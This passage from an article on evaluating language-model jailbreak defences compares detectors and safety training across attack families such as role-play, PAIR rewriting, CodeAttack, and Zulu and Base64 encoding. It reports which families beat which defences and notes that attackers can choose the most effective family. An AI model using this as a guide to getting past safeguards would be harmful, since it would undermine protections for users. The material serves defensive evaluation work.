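$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

and flags a prompt that is far from both. It lets plain harmful requests through because the model normally refuses them anyway.

Suppose two of the similarities each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A prompt that is 0.1 above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt that is 0.1 above average on one and 0.1 below on the other has a distance of about 4.5, because the two values normally rise and fall together. The detector still uses averaged refusal directions, but it also accounts for how ordinary prompts vary around the average.

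The new detector scored fitted attacks on JBShield higher than ordinary prompts in 99% of pairwise comparisons. It caught all 164 of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 133 (81%) at a rate of 1%. When Derya and Sunar fitted new attacks to this detector, the best one succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

They also compared the two detectors on the nine original attack families:

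| Attack family | JBShield | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Suffixes with a template (SAA) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Role-play (AutoDAN) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Splitting up the request (DrAttack) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Indirect clues (Puzzler) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
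| Base64 encoding | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 |

JBShield has the higher average, although it had the advantage of 30 examples from every family. A developer choosing by this average would have picked the detector that failed against fitted attacks. The new detector also misses 42% of PAIR prompts, which is a serious weakness.

The false-alarm rate needs more testing. In their experiments on calibration size, Derya and Sunar set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on the test prompts, so they chose that figure rather than measuring it. Their harmless prompts were everyday instructions. The detector may catch every Zulu and Base64 attack because any prompt in those forms looks unusual, in which case it would also flag harmless prompts in those forms. All the results come from one model.

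### When an attacker chooses the prompt

An average over a benchmark measures the risk from an attacker who picks prompts at random from that benchmark. Real attackers can look for something that works. Suppose a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks from each of nine families and 40% from a tenth. If the families are the same size, the average refusal rate is

$$\frac{9 \times 99\% + 40\%}{10} = 93.1\%.$$

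An attacker who uses the tenth family succeeds 60% of the time. Adding ten more families that the model refuses 99% of the time would raise the average refusal rate to about 96%, but the attacker would succeed just as often.

The attacker can do even better by choosing a family for each request. Let $y_{rf}$ be 1 if family $f$ succeeds on request $r$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ requests and $K$ families. Then

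$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{r,f} y_{rf} \;\le\; \max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_r y_{rf} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_r \max_f y_{rf}.$$

These are, from left to right, the benchmark average, the success rate of the best single family, and the share of requests for which at least one family works. If two families each succeed on 40% of requests, an attacker who tries both could succeed on between 40% and 80%, depending on how many requests both families work on. This overlap can't be calculated from the families' success rates alone, so researchers also need to publish the result for each request.

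The results that Chua and colleagues report for Llama-3.1 8B show how much the average can leave out:

| Defence | Average attack success | Most successful family | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 65.5% | 10.9% |
| CAST | 35.5% | 48.8% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |

Circuit Breakers is an earlier method that trains a model to move its representations of harmful content away from their usual state. Attacks succeed less often on average against HARC than against Circuit Breakers, but the best attack works about equally well against both. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the average attack success rate was 13.3% for HARC alone, compared with 26.0% when Chua and colleagues combined it with another kind of safety training. The most successful attack family reached 34% and 35% respectively,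 so the difference in averages would hardly matter to an attacker who knew which family to use.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to refuse the same harmful requests without HARC's extra terms, reduced the average by almost two thirds but raised CodeAttack's success rate from 35.0% to 45.5%. If the prompts were the same before and after, the bounds given earlier imply that fine-tuning moved at least 10.5% of them from refusal to a harmful answer.

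A defence may be more vulnerable than even the most successful attack family in a benchmark suggests, because an attacker may develop a new attack. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC.

An average works better for harmless requests, since ordinary users are not searching for prompts that the model will wrongly refuse. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. That rate is a good estimate of how often the system would interrupt users, though some flagged requests may have been harmful. An average can still hide a problem for a small group, such as people writing in a less common language.

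### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation starts with paired runs on both harmful and harmless prompts. These invented results show how a researcher could report them:

| Prompts | Refused both times | Answered both times | Changed to refusal | Changed to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 jailbreaks | 110 | 60 | 220 | 10 |
| 400 harmless requests | 12 | 370 | 16 | 2 |

The defence raises refusal from 30% to 82.5% on jailbreaks and from 3.5% to 7% on harmless requests. The table also shows that it worsened the outcome on 10 jailbreaks and 16 harmless requests, which can't be seen from the four rates alone. A request should count as "answered" only if the answer is useful, because otherwise a defence that produces nonsense could appear to have no downside.

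Some attacks adapt to the model, so the attacker would send a different prompt to the defended version. For these, the researcher should run the attack separately against each version and compare the results request by request. Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks from scratch against the defended models.

The harmless set should include requests that resemble attacks, such as ordinary role-play, translation and programming tasks. Harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers revealed the weakness in JBShield's toxic concept on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. The role-play experiments showed that steering can stop attacks but also make a model refuse similar harmless requests.

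Researchers should report results for each attack family and each category of harm, since a defence could stop role-play attacks that seek help with fraud but miss those that seek help with weapons. They should also leave some attack families out of calibration, as Assogba and colleagues did. Testing on new prompts from the calibration families shows only whether the defence works on kinds of attack its designers have already seen. It is better to choose the held-out families before anyone knows which ones the defence handles well.

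Every rate needs a measure of uncertainty, including a rate of zero. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Seeing no failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3%. Zhang and colleagues describe using 50 prompts for each combination of model and attack, so the true rate could be as high as about 6% in each of the many cases where they found no failures. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts per family, or 3,000 for a benchmark with ten families.

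Cunningham and colleagues use a measure that accounts for the attacker's choices. They paid people to search for jailbreaks and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The searchers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation (0.019 per thousand).

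The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a single discovery is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, even if the attempts were independent. They probably were not, since people build on their earlier attempts. The result also depends on who is searching. For an intermediate version of the system, the paid programme found no jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks.

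### Testing more than once

Developers usually test a defence more than once, checking results as they arrive, and may stop when the results look good. Ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests do not account for this. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem for experiments that intervene on a model's internal activity. The solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The researcher can look after every prompt and stop at any time. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the simplest version is

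$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average after $n$ prompts and $\delta$ is the total allowed chance of error, such as 0.05. The formula divides this allowance among all possible sample sizes. After 1,000 prompts, the interval is ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±4.3 for the same kind of interval with a single look.

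Other confidence sequences are much narrower when outcomes vary little, as they do when a model refuses almost everything. In one of Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small, establishing that a set of 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of a behaviour took 102 runs with such a sequence and 1,875 with the simple version.

Developers also tend to concentrate on prompts where the defence seems weak. This is a good way to find failures, but it distorts the average. Asiaee corrects for it by weighting each result by the prompt's probability in the target population divided by its probability in the actual sample. Take the earlier example with ten equal families, and suppose a tester draws 55% of prompts from the weak family and 45% from the rest. The raw failure rate is

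$$0.45 \times 1\% + 0.55 \times 60\% = 33.5\%.$$

Prompts from the weak family get a weight of $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$ and the others get a weight of $0.90/0.45 = 2$, which brings the estimate back to the benchmark's 6.9%. The tester can then report this average alongside a more precise estimate for the weak family.

Choosing the worst of many results introduces another error. Suppose ten families all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the researcher tests 50 prompts from each. The family with the worst result will show a failure rate of about 17% on average, just by chance. Testing that family again on new prompts removes this bias. Asiaee also suggests dividing the allowed chance of error by the number of comparisons, so that a 5% allowance across ten families becomes 0.5% for each interval.

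The final version of a defence needs a test on prompts that played no part in developing it. A confidence sequence covers one fixed failure rate, and revising the defence changes that rate. If the developer chose a revision because it did well on certain prompts, its score on those prompts will probably be too high. The same applies to choosing the best steering strength or number of features.

### The case for averages

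A benchmark average takes little computation and makes defences easy to compare, and researchers can use it to quickly detect that a change has made a model worse. Reporting everything described above would take far more prompts and would be harder to summarise.

Detailed results can also mislead. With 1,000 prompts spread evenly over ten attack families and ten categories of harm, each combination has only ten prompts. The standard error of its refusal rate can be as high as 16 percentage points, so some combinations will look alarming by chance. The aspirin trials showed that false subgroup effects can look convincing. A developer who responds to every apparent weakness could waste effort or make the defence worse elsewhere.

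This is a strong argument against ranking defences by their worst result among 100 tiny groups, but a much weaker one against reporting results for a few attack families chosen in advance, with enough prompts in each. For example, CodeAttack resisted HARC in both Llama and Qwen.

A defence can also work without targeting the specific method an attack uses. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ detects the harmful exchange that results from an attack, so it can stop both attacks that hide a request and attacks that persuade the model to answer. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. Developers may find this kind of evidence more useful than an explanation of each jailbreak.

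But if a defence does not depend on the route an attack takes, it should also work on attack families that its designers did not use. Researchers can test this directly with held-out families and determined attackers, without having to explain why each attack works. A high average score on familiar attacks is not enough to show it, because a defence that had only learned to recognise those attacks would score just as well.
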